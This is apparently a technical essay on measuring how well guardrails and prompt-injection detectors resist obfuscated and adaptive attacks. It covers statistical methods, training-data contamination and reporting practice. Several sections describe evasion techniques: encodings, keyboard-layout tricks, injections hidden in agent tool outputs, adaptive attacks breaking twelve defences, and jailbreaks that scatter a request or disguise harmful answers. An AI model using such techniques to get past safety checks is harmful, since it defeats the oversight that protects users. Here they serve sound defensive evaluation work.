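If a detector reads a language model's activations, updating that model can change the false positive rate even on the same prompts. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and thresholds fixed across 18 comparisons of older and newer models. The false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, although AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. Evaluators using such probes should record the model version and recheck the false positive rate after each update.

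### Comparing each item with its own manipulated version

Suppose a detector catches 90% of 400 harmful requests in plain text and 80% of the same requests when obfuscated. It may miss 40 requests that it caught in plain text, or it may miss more than 40 and catch some that it missed in plain text. Paired scoring distinguishes these cases by comparing the detector's decision on each request with its decision on the obfuscated version.

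| | Obfuscated version flagged | Obfuscated version missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain version flagged** | 310 | 50 |
| **Plain version missed** | 10 | 30 |

The flip rate is the share of items for which the decision changed, here 60 of 400, or 15%. Recall fell by only 10 points because the 10 gains offset some of the 50 losses.

McNemar's test checks whether an imbalance like this could be chance. If obfuscation had no overall effect on recall, a changed decision would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. With b losses and c gains, a common version of the test, used for instance in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), calculates

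(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Here that is 39²/60, or 25.4, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. When fewer than 25 decisions change, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) instead uses an exact test, which treats each change as a coin toss. A small test set can be enough if nearly all the changes go one way. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight of 20 items and breaks one, and the exact test gives a p-value of 0.04.

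The same test can compare two detectors on the same obfuscated prompts, as long as their false positive rates match. Pairing also gives narrower confidence intervals, because some requests are hard to detect in any form. In the example, the 95% interval for the 10-point fall is ±3.7 points with pairing, and ±4.9 points if the evaluator treats the two results as if they came from separate sets of requests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends the paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions.

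*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) used flip rates to test five guardrails. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question, so the researchers added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions. This is similar to testing on obfuscated examples because the questions remain harmful, although adding passages isn't obfuscation. The passages flipped 3% to 24% of decisions, depending on the guardrail, with an average of 10.9%.

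On average, 72% of these flips were losses, where the guardrail had been right before. That share is hard to interpret alone, because a guardrail that starts with 90% recall has nine right decisions to lose for every wrong one it could correct. On 1,569 safe questions, about 14% of decisions flipped, but only 33% of those flips were losses. The passages therefore tended to push decisions towards "safe" for both kinds of question, much as a higher threshold would. The safe questions came from collections designed to provoke false positives, so there were many errors to correct, and ordinary questions would probably show less improvement. Comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate, with and without the passages, would show how much of the lost recall a new threshold could restore.

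A low flip rate doesn't mean that a detector is accurate. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained guardrails to give paraphrases of a chatbot's answer the same score. Training towards the average score often produced the fewest flips, but apparently did so by making the guardrails rate everything as safer, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. Evaluators should therefore report losses and gains separately for harmful and harmless items.

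### The average, the worst obfuscation and the worst version

Evaluators who test several obfuscations need a way to combine the results. Suppose a detector misses 20, 20 and 30 of 100 harmful requests under three obfuscations. The missed requests may be entirely different under each obfuscation, or overlap as much as possible.

| Score | Recall if the misses don't overlap | Recall if they overlap fully | Attacker it models |
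|---|---|---|---|
| Average over obfuscations | 77% | 77% | Picks an obfuscation at random |
| Worst obfuscation | 70% | 70% | Knows which obfuscation works best overall and always uses it |
| Worst version of each request | 30% | 70% | Tries every obfuscation on each request until one gets through |

The average is appropriate when attackers don't know which obfuscations work. A weighted average is better if the evaluator has data on how often real attackers use each one. The worst obfuscation becomes more relevant once people share a successful trick online. Scoring by the worst version is appropriate only when failed attempts have little or no consequence for the attacker. Stimberg and colleagues used this rule for their image benchmark.

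An average across obfuscations can hide a serious weakness to one of them. Oblakov and colleagues applied eight obfuscations to 345 harmful and 450 harmless requests in Russian. Their guardrail missed 4.1% of the plain harmful requests and 12.3% of the obfuscated ones, but 30.7% of those rewritten in an informal style. Its training data included five of the eight obfuscations but not informal rewriting, so the average mostly reflects familiar ones. The false positive rate was highest, at 26.2%, for the obfuscation that imitates typing with the wrong keyboard layout.

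At the same threshold, the false positive rate rose along with the miss rate. No other threshold could restore both original rates, because raising it would cause more misses and lowering it would cause more false positives. Obfuscation therefore made this guardrail worse at separating harmful from harmless requests. The researchers had used the same data during development, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

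A detector's measured recall on its worst obfuscation can be low by chance. If its true recall is 80% on each of 20 obfuscations, and the evaluator tests each on 50 separate requests, the lowest of the 20 measured recalls will average about 69%. Before reporting a weakness, the evaluator should retest the lowest-scoring obfuscation on new requests.

Recall on the worst version also depends on how many versions there are. If each version of a request independently had a 5% chance of getting through, at least one would get through about 10% of the time with two versions and 40% of the time with ten. Scores from benchmarks with different numbers of versions are therefore not comparable. Pinneri and Louizos use a similar rule, counting an answer as flipped if any paraphrase changes the decision. By that measure, the larger Llama Guard 3 flipped on 50% of the answers it had confidently rated unsafe,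 but on only 0.25% of those it had confidently rated safe. The rates for unsafe answers include round figures of 50.00%, 60.00% and 75.00% for different guardrails, which suggests that few answers were confidently rated unsafe.

For harmless prompts, averaging over a prompt's versions usually makes more sense than taking the worst one, because a legitimate user normally sends a prompt in one form. Ideally, evaluators would weight the average by how often each obfuscation occurs in harmless traffic.

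### Low error rates need many examples

A false positive rate of 1% means one error in 100 harmless prompts, so a small test set can't measure it well. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.42% for its guardrail, which is 1 of 238 prompts. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.1% to 2.3%, so this result doesn't establish a rate below 1%. It is strong evidence that the guardrail has fewer false positives than the comparison language model, which flagged 85 of the same 238 prompts.

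When a test finds no errors, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the true error rate. If that rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A detector that flags none of 300 harmless prompts therefore probably has a false positive rate below 1%. The table gives approximate numbers of harmless prompts for three rates.

| False positive rate | Prompts needed to show that the rate is lower, if the detector flags none | Prompts needed to estimate the rate to within half its value |
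|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 290 |
| 1% | 300 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 |

The rule applies to misses too. A detector that catches all of 60 obfuscated attacks could still miss up to 5% of such attacks.

Comparing two detectors also takes more examples than many test sets contain. If D is the share of items on which they disagree and δ is the difference in recall, the number of harmful items needed to detect the difference 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, is about

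n = 7.85 × (D − δ²) / δ².

If the detectors disagree on 15% of items, Miller's sample-size formula, applied to yes-or-no decisions, gives about 460 items to find a 5-point difference and about 1,300 to find a 3-point difference. Sometimes no realistic test set is large enough. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes two language models that gave different results on 241 questions of a benchmark, with one ahead by a single question. Telling them apart would take around 2.4 million questions.

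### Several versions of one request

These calculations assume that the items are independent, but versions of the same request aren't. A detector that misses a request in Base32 is more likely to miss it in Base64. Ten versions of 100 requests therefore provide less information than 1,000 different requests.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this. Let s be 1 if the detector flags a version and 0 if it doesn't, let s̄ be the overall recall, and let n be the total number of versions. The standard error of recall is then

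SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over requests of ( Σ over versions of (s − s̄) )² ).

The inner sum adds up how far the results for one request are from the average. If the detector misses every version of the request, these deviations accumulate, and squaring their total makes the standard error larger. If hits and misses mostly cancel out within each request, clustering makes little difference.

One of Miller's examples is a mathematics test with the same 250 questions in ten languages. The ordinary standard error is 0.86 points, but the clustered one is 1.62, so the 2,500 answers give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error is about three times the ordinary one.

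Oblakov and colleagues' miss rate of 12.3% is based on 2,756 obfuscated prompts made from 345 requests. If the prompts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 1.2 points either way. If the guardrail treated every version of a request alike, the interval would be 3.5 points either way. The true uncertainty is probably in between, and the researchers could calculate it from the individual results. Evaluators avoid this problem when they score only the worst version of each request, because every request then has one result.

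Requests can also share a template or an author. ProtectAI v2 caught all 300 encoded attacks in Akhi's main test, and the rule of three would put its miss rate below 1%. But the attacks were synthetic and similar in structure, so they amount to fewer than 300 independent tests.

### What three families show about a fourth

Suppose an evaluator tests a detector on three obfuscation families, with 300 different requests in each. Recall is 95%, 80% and 35%, an average of 70%. If she treats the 900 results as one sample, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 percentage points.

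That interval describes how precisely she has measured recall on these three families. To estimate average recall on obfuscation families in general, she has a sample of three numbers. Their standard deviation is 31.2 points, so the standard error of the average is 31.2/√3, or 18.0 points. With three observations, a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors, or 78 points, either way. Since recall has to be between 0% and 100%, this interval rules out almost nothing. A prediction for a single new family would be even less certain.

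Clustered standard errors don't solve this problem, because they rely on having many clusters. With each family as a cluster, Miller's formula and the usual 1.96 standard errors would give an interval of ±29 points, which is far too narrow.

More requests from the same families would hardly narrow the interval either. The table shows how the interval shrinks with more families, assuming recall still varies as much between them.

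| Families tested | 95% interval for average recall (points either way) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 78 |
| 5 | 39 |
| 10 | 22 |
| 20 | 15 |
| 40 | 10 |

Even these figures assume that the families are a random sample of those the detector will face. But evaluators choose families they know about, so the sample may leave out the ones attackers prefer.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that two language models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The same reasoning applies to obfuscation families, which are usually far fewer than the questions in a benchmark.

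Fomin compared accuracy on official test sets with accuracy after holding out the whole dataset, and found that it fell by 1.2 points for one dataset and 25.4 for another.

An evaluator with only three families should therefore report each family's result separately, with its own interval (92–97%, 75–84% and 30–41% in this example). These results support claims about new requests in those three families. The 35% on the third family also shows that a detector can do well on two families and poorly on another.

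## How a reported robustness gain can mislead

Suppose a developer reports that a new guardrail catches 80% of obfuscated harmful prompts, while the old one caught 60%. The new guardrail may be better at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. But several other changes could produce the same 20-point gain, and most of them wouldn't help against a new obfuscation. Similar changes can make a detector score much higher on one test than on another, which researchers sometimes take as a sign that it memorised the first test.

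### Rival explanations and their checks

| Rival explanation | How it can produce a gain | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Moved threshold | The new detector flags more of everything. | Compare recall at the same false positive rate. |
| Exposure to the tested obfuscation | The new training data include that obfuscation or a close relative. | Search the training data, then retrain without that family and test again. |
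| Flagging the obfuscation itself | The detector treats all altered text as harmful. | Obfuscate harmless examples in the same way and count the false positives. |
| Changed class mix | One test has more of the class that the detector handles well. | Report recall and the false positive rate separately. |
| Changed definition of the positive class | The two tests count different things as harmful. | Compare a sample of positive examples with what the developers built the detector to flag. |
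| Better clean accuracy | The detector improved on all inputs, obfuscated or not. | Compare the gain with what the clean score predicts. |
| Selection among many runs | The developers report the best of many versions or settings. | Test the chosen version once on data that nobody used to choose it. |

The easiest checks are whether the threshold moved and whether the detector is flagging the obfuscation itself, because they need only the finished detectors and some harmless prompts. Both problems can be large. In the normal-distribution example, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 10% doubled recall. Akhi's detector flagged nearly all harmless encoded prompts after training on encoded attacks.

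Several explanations can apply to the same result, and some of them describe real improvements. It is useful for a guardrail to be more accurate on clean examples, or to catch an obfuscation its developers added to the training data, but neither shows that it can handle an obfuscation it has never seen.

### Exposure to the test

Risse and Böhme found that training on a code change helped detectors against that change but not, on average, against others. The training examples may have to match the test quite exactly. An early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the guardrail from Oblakov and colleagues, missed 67.5% of harmful requests that looked like Russian typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Its training data included this obfuscation, but the training script converted six letters differently from the test script. After the researchers made the scripts agree and rebalanced the training data,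 the miss rate fell to 12.5%. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the researchers don't attribute the whole improvement to the six letters. Still, a reader who saw only the two miss rates could easily mistake a closer match with the test for greater robustness.

Searching the training data gives the most direct evidence of exposure. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors on several benchmarks. One, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. Another, AgentDojo, hides them in the output of tools that an AI agent uses, such as a calendar or a bank account. At a false positive rate of 1% on each benchmark, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the BIPIA injections but only 2.1% of the AgentDojo ones.

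That fall doesn't prove exposure, because the two benchmarks also differ in format. But Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. The true overlap may be larger, since the search could find only verbatim copies.

Overlap doesn't always raise the score. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in a third collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu inserted all 62 into product names that an online shop's tools returned. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the attacks that used the 53 instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those that used the other nine. Nine instructions are too few for a precise comparison, but having seen the wording gave PIGuard no obvious advantage when the surrounding text was new.

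A detector can also benefit from training on the same format as the test, even if it has never seen the test itself. The detector from Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of AgentDojo injections, the highest share in the study. Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks, but the data did include inputs in the style of agent tools. Its score is good evidence that it can detect new attacks in a familiar kind of document, but weaker evidence that it can detect attacks in unfamiliar kinds.

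### Young's public and novel prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts written for the study. Many of the new prompts present a request as academic research or corporate security testing. Every guardrail in the comparison was less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell the most, from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suggests that guardrails may have been trained on the public benchmarks.

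But accuracy combines harmful and harmless prompts, and the public and novel sets contain them in very different proportions. The dataset table's stated totals and the counts in a separate table of errors imply that the public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the novel set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. These counts are uncertain because the dataset table is inconsistent. Its rows contain 610 harmless prompts, but its stated total is 510.

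With these proportions, a guardrail that let every prompt through would be right on 38.5% of the public set and 6.9% of the novel set. It would seem to generalise badly, although it treated every prompt alike. A guardrail that flagged every prompt would seem to improve, from 61.5% to 93.1%.

Young also gives each guardrail's accuracy on all the harmless prompts together. If that accuracy was the same in both sets, recall in each set is

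(accuracy × all prompts − harmless accuracy × harmless prompts) / harmful prompts.

LlamaGuard-3-8B correctly classified 97.3% of the harmless prompts, so its implied recall on the public set is (0.511 × 1,300 − 0.973 × 500)/800, or 22%. The table gives the results for four guardrails.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, novel | Implied recall, public | Implied recall, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
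| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its recall fell by only about 3. Even if its recall had stayed at 22%, the change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts would have lowered its accuracy by about 24 points. Its main weakness is missing most harmful prompts in both sets. The change in mix explains almost none of Qwen3Guard-8B's fall, because it was about equally accurate on harmful and harmless public prompts.

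Class mix also affects the ranking. Young ranks LlamaGuard-3-1B above LlamaGuard-3-8B for generalisation because the 1B model's accuracy fell less, but its implied recall fell more, by about 9 points.

The assumption of equal accuracy on harmless prompts makes little difference, since the novel set has only ten of them. Across the full range from none of the ten right to all ten right, recall on the novel set is between 19% and 27% for LlamaGuard-3-8B, and between 29% and 36% for Qwen3Guard-8B. The calculation also reproduces Young's published recall over both sets for these guardrails, 21.8% and 82.0%, which supports the inferred numbers of prompts.

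Neither guardrail's drop in accuracy proves contamination. LlamaGuard-3-8B's recall hardly drops. Qwen3Guard-8B's does, but the novel prompts differ from the public ones in more than being new. Young's examples include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and a request for a late refund from a customer whose grandmother had died. Young counts it as an error when a guardrail lets prompts like these through, but a guardrail built to stop dangerous content may be right to do so. Young reports that the annotators agreed closely on the labels, but they could still have defined harm more broadly than the guardrail's developers do.

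Other novel prompts hide their purpose behind a plausible professional reason, which could make them harder even for a guardrail that had never seen the public benchmarks. Young acknowledges that the gap could come from such differences rather than memorisation. To separate the two, an evaluator could write new prompts in the style of the public ones. If Qwen3Guard-8B had memorised the public prompts, its recall should fall on these too. If its recall stayed near 91%, the gap would more likely come from trouble with professional framing or a different definition of harm.

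### GuardNet and the wrong kind of positive

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) compares its own small guardrail with several others, including ProtectAI v2, the public detector that Akhi also tested. ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 synthetic prompts, a mixture of prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmless prompts, but 0.000 on a second test, JBB-Behaviors. The paper presents this as evidence of memorisation and "a complete failure to generalize to attacks published after its release".

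*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) describes JBB-Behaviors as 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. Of the harmful requests, 45 come from older datasets. The requests are not prompt injections. For example, one asks for a phishing email that tricks people into giving away their login details, but it doesn't try to override the chatbot's instructions. The jailbreak prompts, which wrap such requests in text meant to get past a chatbot's safety training, are in a separate repository.

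Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* states that the detector identifies prompt injections in English and "does not detect jailbreak attacks", so it is working as intended when it lets through a plain request for a phishing email. The fall from 1.000 to 0.000 therefore mostly reflects a change in what counts as a positive example. Memorisation may have helped on the first test, but the second test can't show whether it did.

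The table that contains the 0.000 is supposed to give each detector's best F1 at any threshold. But 0.000 can't be the best F1 for ProtectAI v2, because a threshold low enough to flag all 200 prompts would give 0.667. The 0.000 must come from a fixed threshold, at which the detector caught none of the harmful requests and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. GuardNet's F1 on this test was 0.714, only slightly better than flagging everything, and it flagged 53% of the harmless requests.

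To find out whether ProtectAI v2 generalises, an evaluator has to test it on new prompt injections, and the results of such tests vary widely. It scored 93.6% on Akhi's main test. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), it caught 88.8% of malicious inputs at a false positive rate of 7.0%. In Liu's test, it caught only 0.5% of AgentDojo injections at a false positive rate of 1%. That result is a far better reason to doubt the detector than its score on JBB-Behaviors, because AgentDojo injections are the kind of attack it is meant to catch.

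The same mismatch can make a general safety guardrail look useless. In the test where ProtectAI v2 caught 88.8%, Llama Guard 3 1B, which Meta built to flag harmful content, did no better than guessing. It flagged 43.7% of the malicious inputs and 45.9% of the harmless ones.

Overall rankings can hide how well a detector does on a particular task. Oblakov and colleagues ranked 35 guardrails by the geometric mean of their scores on 19 groups of benchmarks, and ProtectAI v2 got 0.0003, compared with 0.7641 for the winner. A few extremely low scores can bring a geometric mean close to zero, and many of these benchmarks test for harmful content in general, so the 0.0003 is weak evidence of how well the detector recognises injections.

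### Gains that clean accuracy predicts

A better detector usually does better on obfuscated inputs too. Taori and colleagues proposed a way to separate this general improvement from added robustness. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the changed test, and β gives the acc₂ expected of an ordinary model with the same acc₁. The researchers estimated β from 78 image classifiers built without any special method to make them robust. They first converted each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which makes the relationship between the two accuracies nearly linear.

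Suppose an evaluator does the same for guardrails, using test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. She finds that obfuscation lowers the converted accuracy of ordinary guardrails by 1. A clean accuracy of 90% converts to 2.20. Subtracting 1 gives 1.20, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 77% on obfuscated prompts.

| Guardrail | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on obfuscated prompts | Predicted from clean accuracy | Effective robustness (points) |
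|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| New | 90% | 79% | 77% | +2 |
| Specialised | 70% | 57% | 46% | +11 |

The new guardrail is 19 points more accurate than the old one on obfuscated prompts, but its better clean accuracy predicts 17 of those points. The specialised guardrail has the highest effective robustness, yet it is less accurate than the old one on both kinds of prompt. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in acc₂ from the same model before the intervention. If the new and specialised guardrails were both made by modifying the old one, their relative robustness would be +19 and −3 points. A useful method should have both effective and relative robustness above zero.

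Real models can resemble the specialised guardrail. On a test that used similar frames from the same video, classifiers trained to resist tiny adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But those based on ResNet-50 had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points on the same test.

The method needs enough ordinary detectors to fit a reliable line. With only three or four, an effective robustness of 2 points could easily be error in the fit. The relationship may also be curved. On ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, Taori and colleagues found that classifiers with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 did little better than chance, while among the better classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose steeply with clean accuracy. The same could happen with an adversarial split made from prompts that a particular detector missed, so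 evaluators should plot the results before they rely on a straight-line fit.

Developers can also make a robust model's loss of clean accuracy look smaller by comparing it with a weak ordinary model. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared the clean accuracy of robust image classifiers with that of ordinary ones. The robust models were less accurate on average in all four groups of tests, but the gap was smaller when the ordinary model had the same architecture than when it was the best available.

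### The best of many attempts

Neves and colleagues list fifteen versions of GuardNet and report scores for eight of them on the same 50 synthetic prompts. F1 ranged from 0.72 to 0.92, with the final version scoring highest. Much of that version's score depends on its threshold, since raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. The researchers describe the 50 prompts as a feasibility test and warn against tuning a threshold on test data.

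The final version's F1 fell to 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors, which was used to get an independent result. But the fall doesn't measure how much repeated testing had inflated the first score, because JBB-Behaviors contains a different kind of harmful prompt. Measuring the inflation would require new prompts of the same kinds as the original 50.

The score of a detector built on a language model can also depend on the wording of the prompt that asks for a verdict. Young tried seven such templates with five guardrails. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A developer who tried all seven templates on a new detector, but only one on the old, could report a large gain from the choice of template alone.

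Protect AI reports testing more than 20 configurations of its detector. The company reports an F1 score of 99.93% on its evaluation dataset and 95.49% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not used for training. To interpret these scores, readers would need to know which of this data influenced the choice of configuration.

### A report that makes checking easier

Oblakov and colleagues' report on HiveTraceGuard-Pro has weaknesses, but it is detailed enough for readers to find many of them. Three of their internal test sets influenced development, but they reserved a fourth set of 156 Russian conversations for a single test of the final version.

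The reserved set consisted entirely of attempts to manipulate a chatbot, and the guardrail missed 9.0% of them (95% interval 5.4% to 14.5%). It had missed 11.4% of harmful requests in the main development set, so there is no sign that recall was worse on the reserved data. This is weak reassurance, since the two sets contain different kinds of request and the reserved set has no harmless ones.

A more serious problem was that the guardrail flagged 40 of 71 harmless chatbot replies in the reserved set (56.3%), compared with 4.3% on the main development set. The reserved replies come from role-play conversations that began with a jailbreak, which may explain the difference. Without the reserved set, the researchers would probably have published only the much lower false positive rates from development.

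HiveTraceGuard-Pro had the highest recall of 15 guardrails on a set of 4,417 Russian prompt injections, at 99.9%, but at least 27.1% of those prompts overlap with its training data. Removing the overlapping prompts changed its recall by less than 0.1 percentage points, because it had missed only four prompts in total. The researchers who found the overlap still advise against treating the 99.9% as an independent estimate of generalisation.

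Separate results for each obfuscation show which ones cause the most false positives. The wrong keyboard layout had the highest rate, 26.2%, up from 5.3% on the same 450 harmless requests before the researchers obfuscated them. The rate on all 4,234 clean harmless requests was only 1.6%, and using that as the baseline would make the increase look sixteenfold instead of fivefold.

The report also shows how much the random seed and the choice of benchmarks could affect the results. Three training runs with different seeds had an average F1 of 0.844 on obfuscated inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.011, so a gain of 0.01 in a single run would mean little. The released version, which scored 0.852, was the first run rather than the best of the three. It ranks third of 35 guardrails overall, but fifth without the three groups of benchmarks based on the researchers' own data.

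The researchers released the guardrail but not the training data, their own test sets or the evaluation code, so outsiders can't verify the 27.1% overlap or check whether the obfuscated prompts kept their labels. The researchers also didn't record how often they tested on each development set, which makes it hard to estimate how optimistic those results are. Anyone can still run the released guardrail on new obfuscated prompts, including harmless ones.

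### A reporting checklist

Anyone who reports a robustness gain should state:

- **Claim:** whether the test examples use new items, templates, obfuscations, families or sources, and what the developers held out to make them new.
- **Definition:** what the detector is meant to flag, with a few positive examples from each test set.
- **Counts:** how many harmful and harmless examples each test set contains, how many original requests they come from, and how many passed a label check.
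- **Error rates:** recall and the false positive rate for the old and new detectors, on plain and obfuscated inputs, with intervals.
- **Thresholds:** how the developers set them, and on which data.
- **Exposure:** which obfuscations the training data contain, and how the developers searched for overlap with the tests.
- **Breakdown:** results for each obfuscation, including those on which the new detector did worse.
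- **Baseline:** the clean accuracy of both detectors, and effective robustness if there are enough ordinary detectors to estimate it.
- **Selection:** how many versions, templates and thresholds the developers tried, which data they used to choose, and how much results vary between training runs.
- **Access:** which data, code and model files others can obtain, and which results they can't check without the rest.

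## What a fixed test set cannot show about attackers and deployment

A fixed split can prove that a detector has a weakness but not that it has none. If the detector misses a valid obfuscated prompt, an attacker who knows that obfuscation can use it. Even a detector that flags every prompt in the split has only been shown to stop those manipulations, and an attacker may know others.

### An upper bound on robustness

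Suppose M is the set of all manipulations that the threat model allows, and T is the smaller set in the split. A detector withstands the worst attack on a request only if it flags every valid version that M can produce. Since T is part of M,

share of requests flagged in every version from M ≤ share flagged in every version from T ≤ average recall on T.

If a detector's average recall on the obfuscated test set is 80%, its recall against the worst attack is at most 80%, apart from sampling error, and could be zero. This upper bound doesn't apply to a typical attacker, who may know fewer obfuscation methods than the evaluator and evade the detector less often than the test set suggests.

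When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks against their probe, the average and worst-case results were very different. Only 0.56% of the attempts both succeeded and escaped the probe, but for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one attempt did. If an attacker tried every attack in the collection, the system would block them on at most 72 goals, or 82%. An attacker who also adapted to the probe could only lower that figure.

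The bound holds only if the missed examples are valid, meaning that they still ask for something harmful. Suppose a detector flags every version of 240 out of 400 requests, so its recall against the worst attack seems to be at most 60%. A label check then finds that for 40 of the other 160 requests, the only versions that got through were paraphrases that no longer asked for anything harmful. The correct bound is therefore 70%, and if the detector's true recall were 65%, the original bound would have been false. Invalid examples that the detector flags matter less, because they can loosen the bound but not make it false.

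The same applies to errors in judging a chatbot's answers. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) had people check 600 answers that an automatic grader had scored. The grader had counted two of 100 answers from GPT-5.5 as successful attacks, and the people disagreed both times. Overall, it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. The missed successes make a system look more robust than it is, so the result is still an upper bound on robustness, though the false successes could make that bound too low.

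### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

The true figure can be far below the bound. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The researchers tested two of the defences with both fixed and adaptive attacks on the same benchmark. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and the adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. The fixed attacks alone would have shown only that robustness was at most about 99%, when it was really below 5%.

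Three of the twelve defences train a model on known attacks in the hope that it will also resist new ones. None of the twelve withstood strong adaptive attacks. Kramár and colleagues also write that the techniques in their Google DeepMind study don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. A defence that eventually fails may still be useful if the provider can ban an account after a few suspicious attempts. The twelve defences include some that aren't detectors, such as extra instructions to the chatbot, so the 90% figure doesn't estimate how often adaptive attacks beat detectors in general.

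### Held-out jailbreaks and human red teams at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has tested its guardrails both on held-out examples and against people trying to break them (red teaming). *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that screen prompts and answers for help with weapons of mass destruction. It focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested this design and developed a successor. The table counts a jailbreak as "high-risk" if it got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions.

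| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Red teaming, over 3,000 hours | Nobody got all ten questions answered in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. |
| 2025 improved version | Held-out jailbreak attempts | The system refused over 95%, compared with 14% without the classifiers. |
| 2025 design, retested | Red teaming, 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk jailbreaks |
| 2026 exchange classifier | Red teaming, 226,000 queries | 2 high-risk jailbreaks |
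| 2026 two-stage version | Red teaming, 569,000 queries | 5 high-risk jailbreaks |
| 2026 final system | Red teaming, over 1,700 hours | No jailbreak got answers to all eight questions in the detail of an unguarded model. |

The two 2025 results come from different systems. The 3,000 hours of red teaming tested a prototype that refused far more harmless requests than the improved version did, so they are weak evidence about the improved version, which refused 95% of held-out jailbreaks.

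Red teaming also uncovered a fault in the software around the classifier. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the answers correctly and the software had then let up to 128 more tokens through. A test that scored only the classifier's decisions on a held-out set would have counted those answers as successes for the defence.

The later testing found that two kinds of attack got past the 2025 design. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer prompt. In the other, the attacker gets the chatbot to word its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt. The 2025 output classifier read only the answer, so it sometimes lacked information that more training examples would not have supplied. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads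 the answer together with the prompt.

The red-teaming counts are only weak evidence that the exchange classifier is better. It had less than half as many high-risk jailbreaks per query as the 2025 design. But if every query had the same chance of success against either system, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about 25% of the time. The two systems also guarded different versions of Claude, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

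Human red teaming has the same basic limitation as a fixed split, because it gives results only for the people who took part. No participant in Anthropic's bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues also used a fixed collection of jailbreaks to compare probes with other small classifiers before assembling the final system. Combining the methods this way is sensible because a developer can compare dozens of designs on a fixed set in a day, and red teamers can then concentrate on the one the developer intends to use.

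### What the 2026 safety scores measure

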